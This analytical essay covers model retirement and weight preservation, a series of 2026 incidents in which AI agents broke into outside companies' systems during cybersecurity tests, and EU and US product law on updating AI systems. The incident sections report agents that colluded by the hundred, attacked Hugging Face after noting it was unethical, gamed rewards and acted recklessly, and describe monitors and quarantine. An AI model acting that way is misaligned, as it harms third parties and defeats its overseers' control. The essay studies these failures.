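Tessera and Janus offer another argument that would hold even if Claude had no experiences. Later models learn from text that describes how companies treated earlier ones, and some of their training data comes from those earlier models. If this record shows companies breaking commitments and ignoring preferences, later models may learn to expect the same and cooperate less. Developers need that cooperation because some safety tests work only if a model reports honestly on itself. Tessera and Janus compare this to a repeated game in which a player who cheats early does worse in later rounds.

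They argue that it would be unwise to rely on control alone, because nobody knows whether it will work once AI is far more capable than people. The opposing view, as they present it, is that cooperation will count for nothing by then, so developers should put all their effort into control. They also argue that the two possible failures differ in seriousness. If cooperation fails but control works, people end up with AI that is aligned but subjugated, which they call bad but recoverable. If control fails and developers never seriously tried cooperation, people face a hostile AI with no relationship to fall back on, which is worse and harder to recover from.

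Not relying on control alone is sensible, but that doesn't show that keeping old models running is an effective way to build cooperation. The experiments on emergent misalignment make the proposed mechanism conceivable, but harmful examples often made up most or all of their fine-tuning data. Accounts of retired Claude models are a tiny fraction of a new model's training data, and they are mixed with accounts of stored weights and a newsletter. The size of the effect is a guess until researchers train copies of one model on different accounts of how a company treats its old models and compare their behaviour.

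### Dormant or dead

The #keep4o campaigners often described retirement as death. Tessera and Janus reject that comparison. They say "the model" could refer to the single calculation that produces a fragment of a word, to one conversation, or to the weights. They think the calculation is too brief to count. Conversations end all the time without anyone thinking the model has gone, and the weights remain in storage after retirement. In their view, retirement takes away every future conversation that people could have had with that model.

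This sounds more like dormancy than death. They discuss the objection that retirement only suspends a service, because a company can always load the weights again, while no one can bring back a dead person. They reply that storage preserves the weights but not the model's place in the world, since its users form relationships with other models, its communities break up and its tasks go to competitors. They add that a model that spends five years in storage has fewer conversations in total than one that never stopped.

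The point about relationships is true of the users, but it's harder to see how it applies to the model, because conversations don't change its weights. If Anthropic reloaded Opus 3 after five years and gave it an old chat history, it would reply just as it would have the day after the chat, with no memory of waiting. High prices and unpopularity also reduce the number of conversations a model has, but few people would conclude that a developer wrongs a model by charging too much for it.

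Tessera and Janus also respond to the objection that training produces many intermediate versions of a model, most of which developers discard without regret. They argue that most of these versions continue in the next one, and that the abandoned ones never became part of anyone's life. This explains why people care more about a released model, but it again places most of the loss in the model's relationships, each of which includes a person whose interests nobody disputes.

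They are more convincing when they point out that Anthropic has committed only to being able to bring a model back, not to doing so. Stored weights also become less useful with time unless someone maintains the software that runs them, because a program written for the chips of 2024 may not work on those of 2034. The promise would also end if Anthropic closed. Another organisation would then have to take over the weights, and it might not want the expense.

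Even so, storage is valuable to someone with no opinion about whether models can be harmed. Deletion is permanent, and researchers may learn more about AI welfare over the next ten years. If they conclude that models have interests, Anthropic will still be able to do something for the old ones, and otherwise it will have wasted some disk space. The argument is much weaker for keeping every model running indefinitely, because that costs far more than storage.

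### When the weights are dangerous

Haggstrom accepts much of the case for preservation. He takes the possibility of harm to models seriously and thinks the benefit to research is fairly uncontroversial. His main objection is that stored weights can be stolen. He imagines people discovering, after a new Claude model has been in use for some time, that it is extremely good at designing biological weapons, breaking into computers or improving itself. Anthropic would have to shut it down quickly. If it kept the weights, a thief might take them, or the model or another AI system might copy them out. Haggstrom considers such a discovery plausible because tests before release miss some abilities. He concludes that Anthropic shouldn't have made the promise.

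His objection applies whether the model is a tool or a moral patient, since stolen weights would be equally dangerous either way. But retirement already reduces the risk of theft, because a model in service runs on many machines connected to the internet, while a retired one can be kept on a disk in a locked room. The company's newer models may also be more dangerous than the one it deletes, and a thief would rather have those. Deletion helps most when a model has a dangerous ability that its successors lack, perhaps because the developer discovered the ability and left it out of their training.

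Deleting the weights would also destroy the best way to find out how the model acquired the ability. A reader of Haggstrom's post suggested keeping such a model in a maximum-security facility with no network connection, letting safety researchers study it there, and perhaps setting a date for deletion. Offline storage would be compatible with Anthropic's 2025 promise, but deleting the model on a set date would break that promise unless the company no longer existed by then.

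## The 2026 intrusions by AI agents: faulty test set-up or misbehaving agent

In July 2026, OpenAI locked away a research model after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Haggstrom's reader had suggested doing much the same with dangerous weights. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also entered other organisations' systems without permission that year. Each intrusion happened during a test of how well the model could attack computers, so the companies had to work out whether the test or the model was at fault.

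| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems; Anthropic finds out in August |
| April | The earliest of three further Claude incidents |
| May | Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins checking its own tests and stops all cybersecurity evaluations |
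| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents |
| 4 August | The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports another involving Claude Mythos 5 |
| 5 August | Meta confirms that its Muse Spark model hacked another company |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their investigations |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports that it paused some training |
| 18 September | Google discloses the May intrusions |
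| 28 September | OpenAI halts the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 30 November | Anthropic postpones its next large training run |

The attack on Hugging Face was by far the largest. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Each agent was a separate run of a model on its own task. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

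METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could redact non-public information. The three reviewers didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work, so their report is better evidence of what the agents did than of what would stop them.

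### Whom and what the companies blamed

OpenAI (2026) first described its models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". It also blamed missing safeguards and the company's slow reaction. In late May, a team at OpenAI had noticed agents exchanging messages, but the people who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant those messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with this organisational failure, a third explanation besides a faulty test and a misbehaving agent.

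Anthropic initially blamed the test. The test prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software that surrounds a model and lets it act.

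Meta used the same testing partner as Anthropic, Irregular, and blamed it by name. A Meta spokesperson told CNN reporter Gold that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had given the model internet access. Irregular said it was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Anthropic, by contrast, wrote that it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Google's disclosure, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* summarises it, described what Gemini had done and didn't name a fault in the test.

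Anthropic soon had to revise its explanation. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, so a wrong setting couldn't explain the model's unauthorised actions. By the end of the month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

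In a later assessment, Anthropic called these faults "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". It also withdrew part of its July account, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". Claude had written during the tests that the systems it was attacking were simulated, and Anthropic had treated this as evidence of its motives, as an employer might treat a worker's explanation of an accident. "Biased" and "reckless" are also words used to judge people, but Anthropic adopted them after running experiments on the models.

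### Changing the test, then changing the model

To find out what had gone wrong, Anthropic restarted models from points partway through the original runs and changed the information they saw. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. A clearer prompt would probably have restrained Opus 4.7 more than it would have restrained Mythos 5.

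Anthropic also gave several models the same simulated test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Since the test was the same, the difference came from the models. But the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about predicting their behavior on real systems.

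OpenAI found an even larger effect when it changed the software around a model. In an evaluation it built after the attack, running the model with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A model that is dangerous in one set-up can therefore be much safer in another without retraining.

The tasks also contributed. Before the attack, no OpenAI model had solved any of 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. METR found that the agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Giving an agent an impossible task and no safe way to stop encourages it to look for a way around the rules.

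However, an impossible task doesn't explain why so many agents went on to attack another company. Of 533 agents that were already exchanging messages when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it. METR reports that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but reasoned that it would help the group to cheat. The test didn't force every agent to take part, since a few refused, including one that OpenAI quotes as calling the attack "clearly unethical".

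Anthropic's July incidents required both a faulty test set-up and a misbehaving agent. The company believes they wouldn't have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, but it also thinks Claude should behave well when such protections fail. These views are compatible because an incident can have two necessary causes, and a developer can fix the test set-up without deciding which cause was more to blame.

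The distinction is less clear during training, because a faulty set-up there can produce a badly behaved model. OpenAI found that training had reinforced attempts at elaborate cheating, which became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that it had identified as open to cheating. In simulations, the trained model was willing to attack outside systems to get a high score. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models.

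A mistake in training can end up in the weights, as it did with GPT-4o's flattery. Training mistakes probably aren't the whole explanation, since Anthropic looked for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

### "Rogue" and "escaped"

Press reports often described the intrusions as the models' own doing. AJC (2026) carried a report that Meta's model had accessed the internet "on its own", one of a series of disclosures about models "going rogue". Fortune (2026) wrote that Claude models "broke out" of an isolated test, although Anthropic had reported that the connection was open and that none of the models deliberately tried to escape.

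"Escaped" fairly describes what OpenAI's agents did, since they got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. It doesn't fit Claude, because the testers' mistake meant that Claude didn't have to get past such controls. The UK institute's test had no barrier around the internet connection, so it needed clear limits on what the model could do online and a way to stop it. A reader who thinks every model escaped will want stronger barriers instead.

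"Rogue" suggests that a model abandoned its assigned task, but Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond that task in its four incidents. The word also hides that people had asked these models to attack computers and had removed some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. A company may even benefit from the word because it shifts attention from the company's managers to its model, just as some managers shifted responsibility to an "AI employee".

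The word fits OpenAI's agents better. Some stopped their own tasks to gather information for the group, and some risked failing their tasks to help others cheat. In July, before METR published its findings, another article in Fortune (2026) said that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". It quoted a Hugging Face employee who had worked on the company's report as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He may have been right that there was no malice, but METR later read the agents' reasoning and found that many had noted they were going beyond their task.

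The term "misconfiguration" is equally selective. It refers to the setting that somebody got wrong and leaves out what the model did once it was online, which is the only part a developer can use to decide whether to retrain the model.

### Did the explanation predict the remedy?

If a company's explanation for an intrusion determined its remedy, a company that blamed the test would correct the test, and one that blamed the agent would retrain or withhold the agent.

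| Company | Main explanation | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Models too focused on the test | Tightened its infrastructure; locked away the research model |
| OpenAI, August | Misaligned agents, missing safeguards, slow reaction | Isolated and monitored tests; expanded alignment training; paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| Anthropic, July | Misconfigured test | Stopped cybersecurity evaluations; planned more monitoring and some further training |
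| Anthropic, August and later | Operational failure, biased reasoning and recklessness | Paused higher-risk training; set rules for testing partners; expanded alignment training |
| Meta, August | Partner's misconfiguration | Began an investigation |

The individual fixes closely matched the problems diagnosed. OpenAI had missed early warnings, so it set up alerts that page staff. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. Its agents had persisted with impossible tasks, so it began training models to report a broken task or stop safely. Anthropic now asks testing partners to confirm that every task has a solution and to write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves the connection open, the instruction still applies, but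 the statement about access becomes false and may lead the model to treat the real internet as part of the exercise.

The larger decisions match the explanations less closely. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review and a day before it identified the three incidents. It later paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by 31 August, so the pause must have started while Anthropic's published explanation was still mainly the misconfigured test. If Anthropic had believed that only a setting was wrong, it would have had little reason to pause training.

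Anthropic may have suspected more than it had published, since even in its July report it called Mythos 5's conduct less than ideal. The pause also made sense whether the fault lay in the model or in its training environment. During it, Anthropic built software to detect a model trying to get out of that environment, which is useful in either case. A company can decide to pause before it knows what to repair, so the decision is weak evidence of how it thinks of its model.

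Anthropic had also stopped work for such reasons before the intrusions became known. In February, it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview and restarted from an earlier copy after seeing the model game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. These are ordinary software practices, but Anthropic used them to keep a model from learning bad habits, so someone who thought of the model as an organism would have recommended them too.

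### Severity, pressure and legal risk

The seriousness of each event explains much of the difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's responses. OpenAI's agents worked together by the hundred and also gained control of part of the company's own research systems. At the end of August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run. Anthropic's incidents each involved agents working alone, and the company had resumed most of its training by then. But OpenAI had also placed more blame on its agents from the start, so two companies aren't enough to tell how much of the difference came from severity and how much from the explanation each company gave. OpenAI also cited the capabilities of its forthcoming Astra model as a reason for its stricter safeguards, and these would have mattered even without the attack.

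Public pressure can't easily explain why Anthropic stopped its evaluations. The two affected organisations it had reached hadn't noticed anything, and Anthropic hadn't yet told the public. OpenAI's announcement did prompt the review, though, and Nolan (2026) notes that Anthropic was the second leading developer to reveal a training pause. Pressure grew later, when Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, told Anthropic that its answers to his questions were "insufficient" and asked whether it would hold back training runs as OpenAI had. Anthropic had already announced its pause by then.

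Outside pressure has a clearer effect on what companies disclose. KTVU reports that Google revealed its intrusions after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Meta blamed a partner, but the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) still published a letter with questions about Meta's own safeguards and how it authorises tests with reduced protections.

Legal risk gives companies a reason to describe an intrusion as an accident, ideally one that someone else caused. Meta's statement fits this motive, but it may also be accurate. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, published evidence that their models had acted badly even after recognising signs of danger, which could help someone who wanted to sue them. Fear of liability may have influenced their wording, but it doesn't explain why their accounts became more critical of their own models.

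### Restricting a model without changing it

OpenAI's first major decision about the research model was to restrict it. By 28 July, the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model, and it later wrote that it had quarantined the weights. "Quarantine" comes from disease control, but security engineers have long used it for suspicious files, so OpenAI's use of the word isn't evidence that anyone there thought of the model as an organism.

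This restriction removed the immediate danger and kept the model for later study. But METR couldn't query the model during its investigation, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. Anthropic, by contrast, could restart Mythos 5 and see how it responded to different evidence. The secure facility that Haggstrom's reader proposed would allow this kind of experiment.

Restriction is also useful when retraining only partly works. If newer Claude models still take harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from 80%, the improvement doesn't justify removing the checks. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch such behaviour. The monitors limit what the model can do in tests, and further training aims to make it less likely to cause harm if a monitor fails.

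KTVU reports that OpenAI restricted GPT-6.1 Astra in another way, by halting its release on 28 September after the company's own researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. It reportedly kept the base model, which comes from the first and most expensive stage of training, to train it further.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and kept the material for another version. "Dismissal" is a poor description of this, because the model hadn't started the public job it was meant to do, and an employer can't dismiss someone but keep most of what that person has learned and use it to build a replacement. "Recall" is also wrong, because a manufacturer recalls products that customers already have, and the public hadn't received this one. Recall law raises separate questions about AI products already in use.

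Withholding a model but building the next version from the same base model is like rejecting a prototype but reusing its engine, though a model doesn't divide as cleanly into parts. If the unauthorised behaviour came from the later stages of training, going back to the base model could remove it, just as Anthropic hoped to remove bad habits by discarding three days of training. If the base model already contained part of the tendency, the next version could have it too. OpenAI would need to test the new version as carefully as the one it withheld.

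The cost of training is enough to explain why OpenAI would keep the base model if it could correct the later training. No public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI made this choice because they thought of the model as a prototype, an employee or anything else.

### Anthropic's precautionary delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the decision wasn't a response to a specific incident. Amodei said the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", and he called the decision precautionary, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*.

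The intrusions may still have influenced the delay. Anthropic had learned over the summer that its pre-release tests could miss serious misbehaviour, and it wanted time to improve alignment. But it also wanted to protect its weights from theft, which is a risk however well a model behaves. It would therefore be inaccurate to call the delay a punishment for Claude's conduct in July.

At the same time, Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It delayed full internal use of one advanced model to allow more testing, and planned to try a 14-day wait before using new models to improve later ones. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees into safety and security work.

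Amodei also had commercial and political reasons to consider. Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier and raised $81 billion, so it could afford a delay more easily than a company short of money. In the same essay, he called for the whole industry to slow down and for laws that would block the training or deployment of models whose capabilities outpace their safety. Delaying his own company's model made that argument more credible. This doesn't make the safety reasons insincere, but they weren't the only possible ones.

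He described AI development as a journey through a "most treacherous stretch", which makes slowing down sound sensible. The comparison is about the whole industry and doesn't depend on whether a model is a tool, an employee or an organism. The delay doesn't depend on that either, because the model didn't exist yet and so couldn't have misbehaved or needed a patch. Anthropic moved the start of the model's training from November to January, and said it might wait longer if the safety and security work wasn't good enough by then.

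## Product law and the duty to update, correct or recall

Anthropic decided for itself whether to delay its next model and for how long. A company has less choice once the law treats its AI system as a product. Unlike "digital colleague", a phrase whose implications a manager can ignore, "product" carries statutory duties that a manufacturer can't remove by calling its software a colleague.

### When a changed system counts as a new one

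The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of their purpose, such as choosing between job applicants. Others are part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, has to show in a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, training data and human oversight. Customer service and general conversation aren't on the list of high-risk purposes, so these rules would not have forced the shoe shop to correct its refund agent, or OpenAI to roll back GPT-4o.

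The provider has to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". *Article 3*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines this as a change to a system already on the market that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment. The change must also either affect whether the system meets the requirements or alter the purpose that the provider had assessed. A planned change doesn't count, even if it alters every weight. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, from the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that a substantially modified system should be considered a new one.

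The test for substantial modification doesn't simply depend on whether a change is to the model's weights or to ordinary software. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a retailer that buys a system to rank job applicants. If the retailer lowers its shortlist cut-off, the risks may change although the code and the training data haven't. If it retrains the model on the past year's applications, accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups. Schnurr considers both cases unclear. But if the retailer feeds in staff performance reviews, adds video analysis and starts using the system for promotions, he thinks it has probably made a substantial modification.

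A model's purpose can also change without anyone altering the model. If the shoe shop built a tool that used its rented model to rank CVs, the shop would become the provider of a high-risk system and need a conformity assessment, even though the model's weights would be the same as before.

The European Commission's *Article 43* exempts changes to systems that keep adjusting themselves during use, if the provider determined those changes in advance, at the first assessment. Most chatbots don't learn this way, so their providers would rely on the general exemption for planned changes instead.

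### Correct, withdraw, disable or recall

Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, the businesses using the system. If the provider learns that the system presents a risk, for example to health or safety, it must investigate the causes and tell the authorities.

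Withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching customers. Recall applies to systems that customers already have, and can mean returning them, taking them out of service or disabling them. A company could recall a model that runs on its own servers by switching it off. The definition doesn't require deleting the weights, so the company could recall the model and still store it in the way Anthropic has promised.

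The Act requires a result but lets the provider choose the repair. A provider whose hiring system treats older applicants unfairly could retrain the model, correct the surrounding software or take the system off the market. But it couldn't leave the system unchanged just because few customers had complained.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for AI used for high-risk purposes such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reports that the change entered into force on 27 July 2026.

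### Who pays when an update is missing

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, determines who compensates people harmed by a defective product. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Article 4 lists software as a product, alongside electricity and raw materials. One of the directive's recitals treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU*, a notice on the directive's publication.

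An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When judging this, a court must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after its release.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they released the product. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, provided the cause was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can supply updates counts as having control.

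Suppose a company sells an app that advises people with diabetes on insulin doses. The advice is safe at first, but a year later a stronger type of insulin comes into use and the app recommends too much of it. The company could update the app but doesn't, and a user ends up in hospital. If a court finds the app defective, the company can't defend itself by proving that the app was safe when it was released. If the company does update the app and introduces a different fault, it can be liable for that too.

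The directive doesn't require anyone to supply an update, but other laws can. Prighter's *Recital 31*, from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, explains that the Act imposes the duty to provide security updates, while the directive covers compensation if a missing update causes damage.

The directive wouldn't help the shoe shop recover its sixty refunds, because only individuals can claim compensation under it, and only for losses that result from death, injury, or damage to private property or data. Injury includes medically recognised harm to psychological health. A person who became ill after long conversations with a flattering chatbot could bring a claim, but proving that the flattery caused the illness would be hard. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided the claimant shows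 that what is presumed is likely.

### Retraining an image reader inside and outside a plan

The United States has a more detailed procedure for planned changes to medical devices. In December 2022, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans, under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. In its final guidance for AI devices, issued in 2024, the FDA asks the maker to describe the planned changes, explain how it will retrain, test and release each one, and assess the benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then make the listed changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

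In an invented example, a model detects collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays. The approved plan allows the maker to retrain it on adult X-rays from additional hospitals. A new version must find at least 92% of collapsed lungs and correctly clear at least 90% of healthy ones. The share of collapsed lungs it finds also mustn't fall by more than 2 percentage points on any type of scanner. The maker must test the new version on images kept out of the training data.

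The maker retrains the model twice, with X-rays from different groups of hospitals.

| Test result | Current version | First retraining | Second retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs found | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| Healthy lungs cleared | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| Collapsed lungs found on the oldest scanners | 90% | 91% | 84% |
| Meets the plan's conditions? | – | Yes | No |

The maker can release the first retrained version without asking the FDA again. The second does equally well overall but does worse for patients whose hospitals use old scanners, so the maker can't release it under the plan. The maker can keep the current version in use while it collects more images from those scanners and tries again.

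Now suppose the maker adds children's X-rays to the training data and wants to sell the model to children's hospitals. The plan covers only adults, so this change falls outside it even if the model tests well. A change outside the plan needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and reading children's X-rays clearly could. In the EU, the same extension would change the purpose the provider had assessed, and from August 2028 it would probably require a new conformity assessment.

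A plan of this kind suits a trained model because the maker only has to limit how retraining may change the results, without predicting how the weights will change. But the protection depends on which results the plan requires the maker to measure. Without the condition about scanners, the second version would have passed, much as GPT-4o's flattering update passed tests that didn't measure flattery.

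### Reasons to repair and reasons to wait

The rules don't all push companies in the same direction.

| Rule | If the company changes the system | If it leaves the system alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, substantial modification | New assessment, unless it planned the change | No new assessment |
| AI Act, duty to correct | A successful correction satisfies the duty | It breaks the law if the system doesn't comply |
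| AI Act, systems already on the market | A significant design change brings the full rules into force | Mostly exempt |
| Product Liability Directive | Liable for harm from a defective update | Liable for harm from a missing safety update |
| FDA change plan | No new application for changes inside the plan | No new application |

The exemption for systems already on the market gives the clearest reason to leave a model alone. Under the European Union's omnibus law, the high-risk rules apply to an older system only if its design changes significantly after the new deadline. The company can even go on selling further copies, provided that at least one was lawfully on the market in time. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

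A company could therefore sell the first copy of its recruitment software in November 2027 and continue selling the same version for years without a conformity assessment. If it discovered that the software was unfair to older applicants, the AI Act's duty to correct wouldn't apply, but retraining the model to remove the bias might make the whole set of rules apply. The exemption for planned changes would be little help, because the changes have to be planned in the assessment, which the company would never have carried out. The Product Liability Directive wouldn't put much pressure on the company to fix the software either, since it doesn't cover the loss of a job opportunity. The company would still have to obey laws against discrimination.

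The company behind the insulin app has better incentives to update it. A missing safety update could injure someone and make the company liable, whether or not the AI Act exempts the app. The directive also avoids one possible deterrent to improvement, because releasing a better version doesn't by itself make the old one defective.

Schnurr worries that a broad definition of substantial modification would discourage companies from improving their systems. He wants the definition to keep excluding routine updates, and suggests that regulators could periodically check whether many small updates had added up to a large one. His paper is part of a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which might benefit from a narrow definition, although he alone is responsible for the paper's views. His argument is plausible, but his examples are hypothetical,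 and he doesn't identify a company that left a fault unfixed to avoid an assessment.

Nobody can yet measure this effect of the EU's high-risk rules, because they don't apply until December 2027. The American evidence is only suggestive. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA wrote that the AI devices it had authorised typically used "locked" algorithms, and that changes to them would probably need its review. Fear of a new review may have kept makers from updating their devices, but hospitals may also have preferred devices that didn't change. No study seems to have compared how quickly makers correct similar devices with and without a change plan. Such a comparison could mislead, because companies that expect to make frequent updates have more reason to ask for a plan.

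The cost of a new assessment also depends on how much the provider has to repeat. Schnurr cites the EU's general guide to product rules, which says that a manufacturer needn't repeat tests on aspects that a modification didn't affect. An engineer who replaces a machine's brakes can usually identify those aspects. A provider that retrains a model will find this much harder, because retraining can change behavior unrelated to the training data. When researchers trained models on insecure code, for example, the models began praising Nazis.

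A company can reduce its future costs by planning for many changes in its first assessment. Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically how widely to define that assessment's scope. Regulators will have to judge whether a plan limits the changes or is so vague that it permits almost any retraining.

### The chatbot that Air Canada disowned

Air Canada tried to use a description of its chatbot to avoid liability. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. According to another page on the airline's website, customers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought the tickets, applied afterwards and got no refund.

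In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

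Calling the chatbot an employee wouldn't have helped Air Canada, because employers are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers at work. The airline could avoid responsibility only if the chatbot were legally independent of it, and the chatbot had no such legal status. The case is a small-claims decision that doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault, because customers would otherwise have to sue the chatbot, which has no money to compensate them.

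The decision also shows that a legal description can determine who must pay compensation without requiring anyone to fix the system. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate one passenger, Moffatt, but didn't order it to correct, restrict or withdraw the chatbot, although the prospect of similar claims gave the airline a reason to do so. The Product Liability Directive wouldn't have covered Moffatt's purely financial loss, so a legal system that treats software as a product still needs other rules for misleading statements.

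### "Learning" and "autonomy" in legislation

Critics of human-like wording in legislation fear that it will encourage companies to blame their machines. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. In *Of, for, and by the People*, published the same year, Bryson, Diamantis and Grant objected that people could use such legal persons to shield themselves from liability. The EU didn't adopt the idea.

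The AI Act's language is milder. It defines an AI system as one that operates with some degree of "autonomy" and "infers" how to produce outputs such as decisions. Article 43 refers to systems that "continue to learn". Recital 128 puts "learn" in quotation marks, which suggests the drafters were less comfortable with the word there, and explains that it means automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions. This explanation is clearer than the metaphor and only a few words longer.

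Although both EU laws use the word "learn", they place their duties on companies and other people, not on the software. Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product was defective considers its ability to learn among other circumstances, so that ability can count against the manufacturer. The risk of shifting responsibility to the software is greater when a law gives duties or defences to the AI system itself. California has explicitly ruled out the main defence. Since January 2026, a defendant there who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

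Others reply to the critics that calling an AI system a product is itself misleading, because it implies that somebody decided what the system is for. Schnurr describes a general-purpose agent connected to all of a company's software. During a larger task, the agent might start doing something high-risk, such as screening applicants, although nobody deployed it for that. The AI Act makes a company the provider of a high-risk system if it changes the system's purpose, but here it is unclear who changed the purpose. Deleting the word "autonomy" from the Act wouldn't solve this problem.

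Product law also works best when one company controls the finished product. Schnurr imagines a hospital that uses systems from several vendors. One system rates patients' risk before surgery and passes the ratings to other systems. Its vendor retrains it on newer data, within its approved plan, and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But a system that monitors patients on the ward still sets its alarms using the old pattern of ratings. The monitoring system may miss a patient whose condition is getting worse, even though nobody has changed it and no single vendor has made a substantial modification.

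A similar gap arises when one company fine-tunes another's general-purpose model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that a small change doesn't make the second company the provider of a new model. Neither the AI Act nor the Commission's guidelines specifies who must then ensure that the change complies with the Act, so it's possible that nobody will update the model's documentation.

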